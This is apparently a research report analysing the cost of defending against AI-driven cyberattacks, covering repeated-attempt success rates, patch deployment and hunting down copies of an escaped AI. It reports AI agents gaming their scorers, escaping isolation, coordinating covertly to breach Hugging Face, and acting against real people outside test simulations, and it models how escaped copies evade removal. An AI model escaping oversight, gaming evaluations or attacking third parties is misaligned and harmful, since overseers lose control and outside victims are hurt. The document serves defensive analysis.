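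Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the scarcity of skilled people is already becoming less of a limit on attackers. Defenders have relied on that scarcity for over a decade, they say, because it confined attackers to valuable targets or generic automated attacks. AI agents can work on thousands of targets in parallel and adapt to each one, so small and badly maintained systems that attackers used to ignore become worth attacking. The agents don't need to be expert hackers, because an attacker can tolerate a high failure rate when attempts are cheap.

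Zhuo and colleagues say that agents can keep probing thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, but they don't estimate the price of an attempt. Their claim fits the top row of the table much better than the third. At $12,500 per attempt and a 30% success rate, each success costs about $42,000, and a small business with an old web server is unlikely to be worth that much to a criminal. But prices are falling, and attackers may not need the best model. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

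Zhuo and colleagues also consider whether attackers will be slow to adopt AI agents, because real attacks demand stealth and reliability and the agents often fail. They reply that phishing kits were unreliable at first and still made money. That is a fair answer for criminals, who can try again after a failure, but a weaker one for an escaped AI that needs to avoid discovery, since a failure that defenders notice could make it lose the machines it is running on.

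Defenders can also push the cost of an attack back up. Herley suggests filling the internet with phantom targets, such as fake bank accounts, to waste attackers' effort. If there were nine convincing decoys for every real network, an attacker who couldn't tell them apart would pay ten times as much for each success, or about $420,000 instead of $42,000. The increase would be smaller if an agent learned to recognise a decoy long before it had spent its whole budget, which might happen.

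### Success over repeated runs

The most useful public measurements of repeated attempts come from AISI's "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that runs from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos became the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of its ten runs. It completed an average of 22 steps over all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

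A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results below, along with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the second simulation, "Cooling Tower", the April version of Mythos had got stuck on the simulated office computers and never reached the industrial control systems.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
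| Mythos, April | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the improvement between April and May could partly be luck. If the true rates were 30% and 60% and the runs were independent, an attacker would need 13 attempts at the lower rate, or 6 at the higher, for a 99% chance of at least one success. Thirteen attempts would cost about $162,500.

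Those numbers apply to an easy target. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, so they didn't have to get past its outer defences. The network had no active defenders and lacked many of the security tools that real companies use, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but couldn't tell from the tests whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. In Lohn's terms, the tests measure p for a set of layers with the detection rate set to zero.

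AISI said in April that it would build simulations with monitoring and real-time response, but no headline on its blog up to October 2026 announces results from one. Later testing has raised other doubts about the measurements. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so some recorded successes may have come from shortcuts that a real network wouldn't offer. In a later exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on an old and a new simulation and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the simulations.

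An attacker can't always replace one long attempt with many short ones. No model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. An attacker with 100 million tokens could therefore make one long attempt, or perhaps three shorter ones with some chance of success, but ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would probably all fail. About 8% of AISI's smaller cyber tasks were also solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens.

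AISI explains that a long run lets an agent explore and correct its mistakes, while several separate runs give it more chances to get everything right in a single run. Longer runs help newer models most. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could do with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. A defender who can interrupt an intruder every few hours might therefore prevent the AI from ever getting a run long enough to succeed.

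### When more tries add little

Repeated tries can be much less effective when some targets are harder than others, a difference that the layer formula ignores. Suppose an attacker tries each target k times and every target falls to a single try with a chance of one half. After ten tries, (1/2)^10 of the targets are still standing, or about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose instead that the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is still one half, but the share left standing is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, where p here means the chance that one try succeeds against a given target:

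∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

After ten tries, 1 target in 11 has still not been breached. The next table adds a more uneven case, in which every try succeeds against half the targets and none succeeds against the other half.

| Tries per target | Still standing: every chance is one half | Still standing: chances spread evenly | Still standing: half always fall, half never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
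| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | practically none | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.1% | 50% |

One try at each target can't distinguish these cases. They differ on later tries, because the easy targets fall early and the attacker is left with the hard ones. In the evenly spread case, a target that has survived nine tries has a 1 in 11 chance of falling to the tenth, and one that has survived 99 has a 1 in 101 chance of falling to the hundredth.

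An attacker that weighs costs would therefore give up on some targets. If a breach is worth $125,000 and an attempt costs $12,500, another attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is at least one in ten. The attacker stops after nine attempts per target, leaving a tenth of the targets unbreached. If an attempt costs $125, the attacker continues for 999 attempts and leaves one target in a thousand. In this example, the share of targets that survive equals the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a breach. Cheap attempts therefore matter a lot even when they add up badly.

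Researchers have found the same pattern when AI models try problems repeatedly. They usually measure pass@k, the average chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why the average over a set of problems improves far more slowly with more tries, even though the chance of failing at any single problem falls exponentially.

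The decline is slow because many problems have a chance of success close to zero. If the number of problems with chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small, the share left unsolved after k tries falls roughly as 1/k^b, and the paper proves that this slow decline occurs only when the chances are distributed this way. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law for large k. If the chances are spread evenly, b = 1, and halving the number of unsolved problems takes twice as many tries. It takes four times as many with b = 1/2 and sixteen times as many with b = 1/4. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) obtains a similar decline from a flexible family of curves for the chance of failure, and finds that most of the questions in its difficult test sets were hard for the models it examined.

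The model that does best on one try may not be the most dangerous one to run in large numbers. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two sets of three problems. The chances of success on the first try are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in one set, averaging about 53%, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the other, averaging about 13%. After 100 tries, the average chance of at least one success is about 70% for the first set and close to 100% for the second. An attacker with many copies might therefore prefer a model with a small chance of success against every target to one that is excellent against most targets but almost always fails against the rest.

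These studies concern problems in fields such as coding, where a program can check each answer and a wrong one does no harm. In an attack on a live network, a failed attempt can alert the defender. The shape of the curve for real targets is also unknown. AISI's ten runs were too few to show it, since a target with a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling in each run would survive all ten about 99% of the time and look safe. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compares ways of predicting success in 1,000 tries from far fewer tries, and a similar method for attacks would be very useful to defenders.

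Differences in how easily targets fall don't help a defender who has to prevent every breach. If two targets each have a 50% chance of falling to one try, there is a 25% chance that both survive the first round. If one always falls and the other never does, the average chance is the same, but a breach is certain. Unevenness therefore limits how many targets the attacker takes but makes it more likely to take at least one. A defender that can absorb losses has less to fear from repeated tries than the layer formula suggests, while one holding L very low should worry more about its weakest targets and strengthen them first.

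### The attack on Hugging Face

The copies discussed so far worked separately, but in July 2026 a large number worked together. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and a highly capable internal model was mainly responsible for the break-ins.

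In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not intended them to have. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

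Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They began looking for a way to trick the program that scored them, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. On July 10 one agent found working login details exposed on the internet and posted them to the others. Early the next day it found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. After a second agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined in. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the channel during this period quickly took part.

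Once the agents had a way in, they were mostly adding labour to a single attack, so it would be wrong to count them as 700 independent attempts. If each had searched alone with a 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been 99.9%. A defender might have stopped all the agents by closing their one opening early enough, which would not work against 700 attackers using different openings.

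The same behaviour hurts a defender who relies on attackers learning separately. Lohn assumed that attackers wouldn't share what they learn, but these agents shared it within hours, despite having different tasks and not all running on the same model. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. Other agents recruited them for this, often choosing ones with little budget left. An attacker whose copies will give up their own chances of success has less to lose from each failed attempt than a gang whose members want to avoid prison.

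Wijk and colleagues believe that cooperation also let the group reach several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The layer formula can't represent this because it calculates the group's chance of success from the chances of separate attempts. If each attempt is hopeless, the formula predicts that a thousand of them will be nearly hopeless too. The incident suggests that this may be false when copies can divide up the work.

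Only a small fraction of the agents that OpenAI started used the channel to coordinate, and those that did sometimes duplicated each other's work or came into conflict over shared tools. One agent acted as a central organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Activity fell sharply after many runs ended on July 12, including those of all the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended then, and they think a lack of useful results also contributed to the drop in activity. The agents used computing power that OpenAI supplied, so the attack cost them nothing but could last only as long as their runs.

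The evidence also has gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the main events between July 7 and July 13. They had about 1,300 extremely long agent transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even so, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, studying a million attempts would cost a defender about $300 million.

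## Whether one repair can protect many targets

A single repair can close the same opening on many targets, just as closing one opening might have stopped all the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But installation is slow and often incomplete, and in 2026 AI systems were finding flaws much faster than people could fix them.

### One-time costs and installation costs

A repair has three steps: finding the flaw, writing and testing the fix, and installing it on each target. Defenders pay for the first two once, however many targets there are. If F is that one-time cost and g is the cost of installing the fix on one target, the bill for T targets is

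F + g × T

In the earlier comparison with interdiction, F was $5 million and g was $500. The table adds a case in which the software updates itself and the owner only has to check that it still works, which costs $5 per target. All these prices are invented.

| Targets | Bill at $500 per target | Installation's share | Bill at $5 per target | Installation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5.5 million | 9% | $5.005 million | 0.1% |
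| 10,000 | $10 million | 50% | $5.05 million | 1% |
| 100,000 | $55 million | 91% | $5.5 million | 9% |
| 1 million | $505 million | 99% | $10 million | 50% |

Doubling the number of targets raises the bill by a percentage equal to installation's share of the original bill. At $500 per target, going from 1,000 targets to 2,000 adds only 9%, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 adds 91%. Installation is half the bill when T = F/g, which is 10,000 targets at $500 each and a million at $5. The bill barely grows with T well below that number, but well above it the bill grows in proportion to T, as it does when every owner buys separate defences, though probably at a lower price per target.

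So far AI has mostly lowered F, the one-time cost. If it halved F and each target still cost $500, defenders of 1,000 targets would save 45% of their total bill, but defenders of a million would save only 0.5%.

IBM and Red Hat estimated the cost of repairing a hypothetical flaw in a tool that helps Java programs exchange data. As Kumari reports in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, they thought 285,000 of the three million Java applications in use could contain it, and that fixing each one separately could take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million. That comes to 20 hours and $2,500 per application. A ready-made fix would avoid some of this work, but each owner would still have to find the affected application, test the fix and install it. Even if that took only two hours per application, it would cost $71 million in total, far more than most fixes cost to write.

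### Finding flaws and writing fixes

By May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet relies on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the scans turned up 23,019 possible flaws, of which Mythos rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the 1,752, so these percentages might be higher or lower for the flaws that weren't checked.

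Anthropic estimates that it had reported 530 of these serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that maintainers never announced. But several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, in which case slower patches will raise it.

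Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the discoveries but complained that maintainers had patched almost none of them and that Anthropic expected people to trust its data without seeing the details.

Checking reports also takes a lot of work. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026. Just over 400 reports in a year led to 43 published flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. An expert therefore had to read and answer about nine reports for each published flaw, and showing that something can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can, so F includes the cost of rejecting false alarms. These figures are consistent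 with Anthropic's 90.6%, because OpenSSL gets reports from anyone using any tool, and some describe real bugs that hardly affect security.

Some projects have stopped paying for reports. Curl, a tool for transferring data, ended its reward programme, and Google suspended, from October 2026, its own programme for open-source software, as TechRadar reports in *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Another solution is for whoever runs the AI to check its findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

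Organisations that fix their own code can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, and Anthropic says its business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In August 2025, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argued in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that writing fixes wasn't what held defenders back, because 96.9% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported were fixed before its deadline for publishing them. Writing fixes now seems to hold back projects that depend on volunteers.

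By 13 November 2026, researchers and software makers had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). Microsoft published about 100 a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*). The increase doesn't show that software is getting worse, because a newly found flaw can be old. Google used AI-generated tests to find an OpenSSL flaw that may have been there for around two decades (FOSS Force, 2026, *Fresh Eyes on Old Code*).

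If the stock of old flaws is finite, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the flood should eventually subside. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said in November that he saw signs of a peak. The security consultant John Strand disagrees, arguing in Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities* that defenders can't find all the flaws because software keeps changing. It is too early to tell who is right. Meanwhile, the backlog violates Majumdar and Chavan's assumption that the defender repairs every discovered attack before the next round.

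### Installing fixes before attackers arrive

A fix protects a target only once the target's owner installs it. Verizon studied how over 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists in a public catalogue. These should be the most urgent flaws to repair, but organisations fully repaired only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to fully repair them rose from 32 days to 43.

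Qualys, which sells tools for managing such repairs, supplied data for the Verizon report. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts 527 million instances in 2025 of a listed flaw on a system, nearly eight times as many as four years earlier. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, and owners had no near-term prospect of closing about 9%. The median instance took only nine days to close after detection, so owners fixed many systems quickly and left others open for months. Qualys presumably collected these records from its customers, who at least look for flaws, so organisations in general may do worse.

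Leaving even a few installations unrepaired is a serious problem for a defender who wants no breaches at all. If each installation independently had a 9% chance of staying open, a defender with 50 of them would have less than a 1% chance of closing them all. In reality the open ones are probably concentrated in neglected organisations, which helps careful owners more than it helps a government trying to protect everyone.

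Attackers usually move faster than this. Rapid7, a security company, tracked 43 high- or critical-severity flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. The average time from disclosure to attack was three days, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). Google measures from the release of a patch instead. It estimates that exploitation began an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Installing patches faster could not have prevented the attacks that began before a patch was released.

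Both sets of figures leave out the far larger number of flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says that the surge in discovered flaws hasn't led to a surge in exploitation, and that only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked mention AI as a working part of an attack. This is reassuring about criminals in 2026, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that could try every newly disclosed flaw on every target it could reach, because people still chose the targets and objectives in the documented cases.

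Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who used GPT-4 to write a working attack from the patches for a flaw in a remote-login library. Murphy and Stone also report that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the projects' code histories. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who wants projects to write and release patches faster. Sometimes a fix is public but missing from the finished product. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research on fixes that developers had added to a project's main code but not to a released version.

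Defenders could respond by installing every update sooner. In October 2026 CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with four newly exploited flaws, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026). However, a rushed update can break the system it was meant to protect. Hendrix and Faler link outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November to hurried patching, though the evidence they cite is only suggestive. g should include the cost of testing and of the occasional outage.

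Bundling fixes makes each one cheaper to install. If a single update could carry all 1,415 of Microsoft's October fixes, a $500 installation would cost each target about 35 cents per fix. In practice, the fixes cover many products, and an owner who can't accept one fix in a bundle may have to delay the others too. Even so, the installation bill grows much more slowly than the number of flaws.

There is little direct evidence of what this costs one organisation. Bank of America added 1,000 contractors to the 3,000 people it already had in the area, mainly to patch flaws that AI had found, according to ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. Software repairs and unrelated work on money-laundering rules together added more than $200 million to its third-quarter expenses. The bank didn't separate the two or disclose how many flaws it fixed,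 so outsiders can't calculate the cost per repair. Its chief executive expects the cost to fall as the backlog clears.

### Organisations that adopt defences late

A bank that can hire 1,000 contractors is an unusually capable defender. Murphy and Stone are more concerned with what they call trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. They argue that people debating whether AI favours attack or defence assume defenders will spend more as the danger grows, and so mostly overlook these organisations. A trailing-edge organisation may spend almost nothing on security until someone attacks it.

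Organisations that neglected security have often escaped harm, partly because skilled attackers were scarce and partly because those attackers feared arrest. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken that deterrent too, by removing the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify attackers. They also expect attackers to exploit new flaws sooner, so an organisation that only caught up with today's best practice would still be too slow to fix them.

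The evidence that many organisations lag behind on basic security is fairly strong. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in security during the previous year. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have protected them.

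A shared repair can fail because one system never receives it, as happened at the credit-reporting company Equifax. Apache announced a flaw in its Struts software on 6 March 2017, and Equifax patched most of its systems within days. It missed one old web application because it relied on employees to remember which software was running where. Attackers broke in on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. An internal audit had recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory years before.

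These cases show the damage that slow installation of repairs can do, but they predate capable AI attackers. The prediction of a surge in attacks on trailing-edge organisations still rests on argument, and Rapid7's figures suggest that the surge hadn't arrived by the autumn of 2026.

Murphy and Stone recommend five changes for firms:

- give one senior person the authority to make security changes
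- consider suppliers' security records before buying from them
- measure how long patches take to reach every affected machine
- use AI tools to review the firm's own code
- keep a complete catalogue of devices and software

Three of these changes (the authority, the measurement and the catalogue) would mostly speed up installation, where the 2026 evidence shows the longest delays. AI might also help to build the catalogue, but Murphy and Stone note that connecting such tools to a company's network is expensive because every network is different. Tools that review code are easier to share because there are relatively few programming languages. In terms of the formula, AI tools spread F over many users more easily than they reduce g.

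Proposals for governments include letting people sue a company that loses their data after failing to meet legal security standards, subsidising audits and other security services for small organisations, and funding defensive technology that doesn't need each firm's cooperation. The right to sue would not cover every attack by an AI. If an AI took over a company's server only to run another copy of itself, it might steal no personal data, and the people it attacked from that server would then have no claim against the company under this rule.

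Waiting could also make each repair more expensive. Security staff are already scarce, and if a wave of attacks made every late adopter look for help at once, g would rise just when they needed to install the most fixes. Murphy and Stone don't estimate the size of this effect or the cost of their remedies.

### Devices without updates and systems without a common fix

Even after a flaw is fixed, some targets have no update to install. When the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL became public in 2014, owners of web servers could update quickly, but owners of industrial controllers and network equipment had to wait for each manufacturer to build and test a new version. Some of those manufacturers had gone out of business, so their products never received a fix.

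Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that nearly 40% of the flaws attackers targeted most in 2025 affected devices whose makers no longer supported them. About 32% of the most-targeted flaws were at least ten years old, according to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* (2026). Because the sample includes only the most-targeted flaws, it doesn't show what share of all devices can no longer be repaired.

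The owner of a device that can't be updated has to replace it or shield it. Suppose an update costs $500 per target, but 5% of 100,000 targets can't take it and cost $20,000 each to replace. Updating the other 95,000 costs $47.5 million, replacing the 5,000 costs $100 million, and the fix itself costs $5 million. The replacements then make up about two-thirds of the total. Taking the device off the internet may be much cheaper, if it can still do its job offline.

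Owners of custom systems can install a fix, but somebody has to write a separate one for each system. The total cost becomes (F + g) × T, and interdiction becomes the better use of money at a much smaller number of targets. Attackers used to face the same problem. Zhuo and colleagues note that the cost of developing an attack doesn't depend on how many people use the software, so attackers concentrated on popular products, where they could spread that cost over many victims. As AI agents lower that cost, custom systems lose the protection of having few users.

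AI also lowers the defender's cost of finding and fixing flaws in custom code. Owners who can't share a repair can still use the same tool to write their own, as Anthropic's business customers did. They can also share warnings, which is what Bono's signal correlation measures. This helps most when an owner has the source code and someone competent to test changes, and it does little for a factory running a controller that nobody there understands.

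### One flaw in many targets

Shared software makes repairs cheaper, but it also exposes many targets to the same flaw. About a quarter of the most-targeted flaws in the Talos study affected widely used frameworks and libraries. One of them, Log4Shell, was still among the ten most targeted four years after its disclosure, partly because the affected library is buried deep inside other products, and their owners may not know it is there.

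Security products can be a common weakness too. In March 2026, Cisco fixed a flaw that let outsiders take complete control of its program for managing many firewalls from one place. In September, its researchers confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw. They attribute one set of break-ins to the Russian state group Sandworm. In those break-ins, the attackers entered through this flaw or a second one and copied the settings of the firewalls the program managed, as Help Net Security reports in *Cisco FMC bugs exploited by nation-state and ransomware actors* (2026).

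Whether owners should use different products to avoid sharing a flaw depends on how many losses the defender can survive. Suppose 1,000 targets all run one product, which has a 1% chance this year of a flaw that lets an attacker take them all. Now suppose 100 targets run each of ten products, and each product has an independent 1% chance of such a flaw. The expected loss is ten targets either way, but using one product carries a 1% chance of losing all 1,000, while using ten carries a 9.6% chance of losing at least 100 and almost no chance of losing everything.

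A defender who can't tolerate any breach should therefore prefer the single product, which also needs only one fix at a time. A defender who could recover from losing 100 targets but not 1,000 should prefer ten products and pay F for each. The example assumes that popularity doesn't change the risk, which is doubtful because a product with more users attracts both more attackers and more people looking for flaws to fix.

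Attackers may also use the update system itself to reach targets. In December 2024 attackers broke into the system that builds software for Ultralytics, an open-source computer-vision project, and put malicious code into packages that users then downloaded. Four releases had to be removed. Automatic updates bring g close to zero for the defender, but an AI that took control of a popular update system could reach every target just as cheaply.

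### People, physical sites and biological threats

Fixing software flaws doesn't stop attackers from deceiving the people who use the software. Voice phishing, in which an attacker deceives someone by phone, began 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and email phishing began 6%, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). For intrusions into cloud systems, Kovacs reports that voice phishing accounted for 23% and software flaws for only 6%. These figures cover only attacks serious enough for someone to call in Mandiant.

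Part of the problem does have a shared repair. Kutscher credits better automatic controls for the decline of email phishing, but attackers then switched to the phone. Losses can be large, as when the Italian bank Fideuram sent €95 million to fraudsters posing as senior executives and a lawyer. Cybernews counts this case among AI-powered attacks in *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*. Such figures indicate how often deception works and what it costs the victim, but not what it would cost to make people harder to deceive. Training probably resembles g, since an employer has to pay for it with every new employee, while a rule that two people must approve each large payment costs little to copy from one company to another. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't based on measured prices.

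At physical sites, one engineer can design a better fence for every site, but each site still has to buy one, so nearly all of the cost is g × T. Bier and Jamshidi's estimates for Wisconsin provide some evidence on this cost. They imply about $720,000 per site to divide the risk by e, though the doubts about risk scores apply to that figure. A pumping station may need protection against both physical and online attacks, because an attacker who can't get over the fence might still reach the pump's controls through the internet.

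Claims about the cost of defending against biological threats rest only on argument. Murphy and Stone observe that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, while someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, so biological attempts should be fewer and more expensive. A vaccine has the same cost structure as a software patch, because it is developed once but each person needs a dose. However, its developers usually need to know which disease they are fighting. The air filters that Buterin favours could work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones. Somebody would still have to install and maintain them in every building, and no measured cost supports his expectation that advanced technology will make this cheap.

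## Whether an attacker with many copies can be found and removed

Removing the attacker's copies spares the defender the cost of hardening every target, but the defender has to find them all, because any copy it misses can start multiplying again. Success depends on how thoroughly the defender can search, how fast it can act and what surviving copies need to multiply.

### From the first alarm to the last copy

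Somebody has to notice the attack, work out who or what is behind it, locate the computers running the copies, shut the copies off and keep them from returning. The attacker keeps working during all five steps, so delay at the start makes the rest harder.

Defenders can quickly notice copies that run on a system they monitor. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during the exercise in which agents acted outside its simulations. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. AISI traced the problem to 10 of the 122 runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The hour doesn't include any time that passed before anyone noticed. AISI also knew which agents were running and could stop them itself, which would be harder for anyone to do with copies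 on strangers' machines.

Attribution may take much longer. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. In the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack, and they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. RAND didn't tell them that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it until the second turn, about a week later in game time. RAND chose that delay rather than measuring it, but a government that blamed a rival state during such a week might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

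Private companies are often best placed to find copies and shut them down. A cloud provider knows which customer rents each machine and can suspend the account. An internet provider can warn a customer whose computer is infected or cut off the connection. Neither can do much outside its own network, so a wider search requires the government.

Legal powers vary with the kind of organisation, which otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, discuss with defensive AI systems in mind. The same limits would apply to human investigators:

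- A private security company can defend a client's servers but has few legal options outside them.
- Police have wider powers, but only once somebody breaks the law and only on their own state's territory.
- An army can act abroad under the law of war, though typically not against its own citizens, and other states may treat its operation as an act of war.
- Security services can work secretly at home or abroad, with a similar risk of escalation if another state finds out.

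These categories are broad, and the details depend on each country's law. An escaped AI can ignore them all and run on any server it manages to enter. As otto.barten and Martin point out, the defender may have its own advantages, such as lawful access to money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

That cooperation has to extend to every country where copies are running. If there are 20 such countries and each government helps with 95% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 help is about 36%. Allies would probably decide together, which makes it more likely that all of them help, but one unwilling state could still shelter the last copies.

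### The odds of finding every copy

If a search independently has a 99% chance of finding each of 500 hidden copies, its chance of finding them all is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and it misses five on average. Reducing the miss rate tenfold, to one copy in a thousand, raises the chance of finding all 500 to about 61%. But if the attacker also runs ten times as many copies, the chance of finding them all falls back to about 0.7%.

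A second search helps a great deal if it uses a different method and misses different copies. Two independent searches that each find 99% of copies together miss one in 10,000, which gives a 95% chance of finding all 500. The number of searches needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, as the number of layers did with the number of attempts. Repeated searches also have the same weakness as layers. If a few copies sit on machines that no method can examine, such as a private server in an uncooperative country, more searches will not find them.

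Assuming that each copy is found or missed independently may also make the problem look harder than it is. Copies of one AI probably use similar software and need similar files, so investigators who learned to recognise one could look for the rest in the same way. In the extreme case, where one sign reveals either every copy or none, a 99% chance of finding any given copy is also a 99% chance of finding all of them.

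Copies that communicate with each other are even easier to trace. The Hugging Face agents shared a channel, and anyone who gained access to it could have used it to list the participants. An AI whose copies didn't communicate would be harder to find, but the copies couldn't share discoveries or divide up work.

### Removing copies faster than they multiply

A defender doesn't have to find every copy at once if it can keep removing them faster than they multiply. Suppose the number of copies doubles in each period, after which the defender removes a share r of them. The number changes by a factor of

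2 × (1 − r)

which is below one only when r is more than a half. The table starts with 500 copies.

| Share removed in each period | Copies after one period | Periods until fewer than one is left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 600 | never |
| 50% | 500 | never |
| 60% | 400 | 28 |
| 75% | 250 | 9 |
| 90% | 100 | 4 |

Removing 60% of the copies each period eventually eliminates them, but they keep attacking while their numbers fall. If we add up the copies present at the start of each period, the total is about 2,500 when the defender removes 60% and about 625 when the defender removes 90%. If each copy makes the same number of attempts per period, M is four times as large at the 60% rate.

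A single operation achieves much less. Removing 90% of the original 500 copies once leaves 50, which grow back to 500 in about 3.3 doublings. If the operation removes 99%, recovery takes about 6.6 doublings. With a doubling every week, recovery takes about 23 days after a 90% removal and 46 days after a 99% removal.

The same condition limits how long the whole interdiction process can take. If copies would double every week when left alone, and the defender catches them at a steady rate, the average copy must survive for less than about ten days (the doubling time divided by ln 2). Attribution as slow as OpenAI's would take most of that time. Later copies should take less time, since investigators only have to identify the attacker once.

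### What copies need to grow back

No attacker can keep doubling forever. Each new copy needs suitable hardware, either stolen or paid for, and access to the model's weights.

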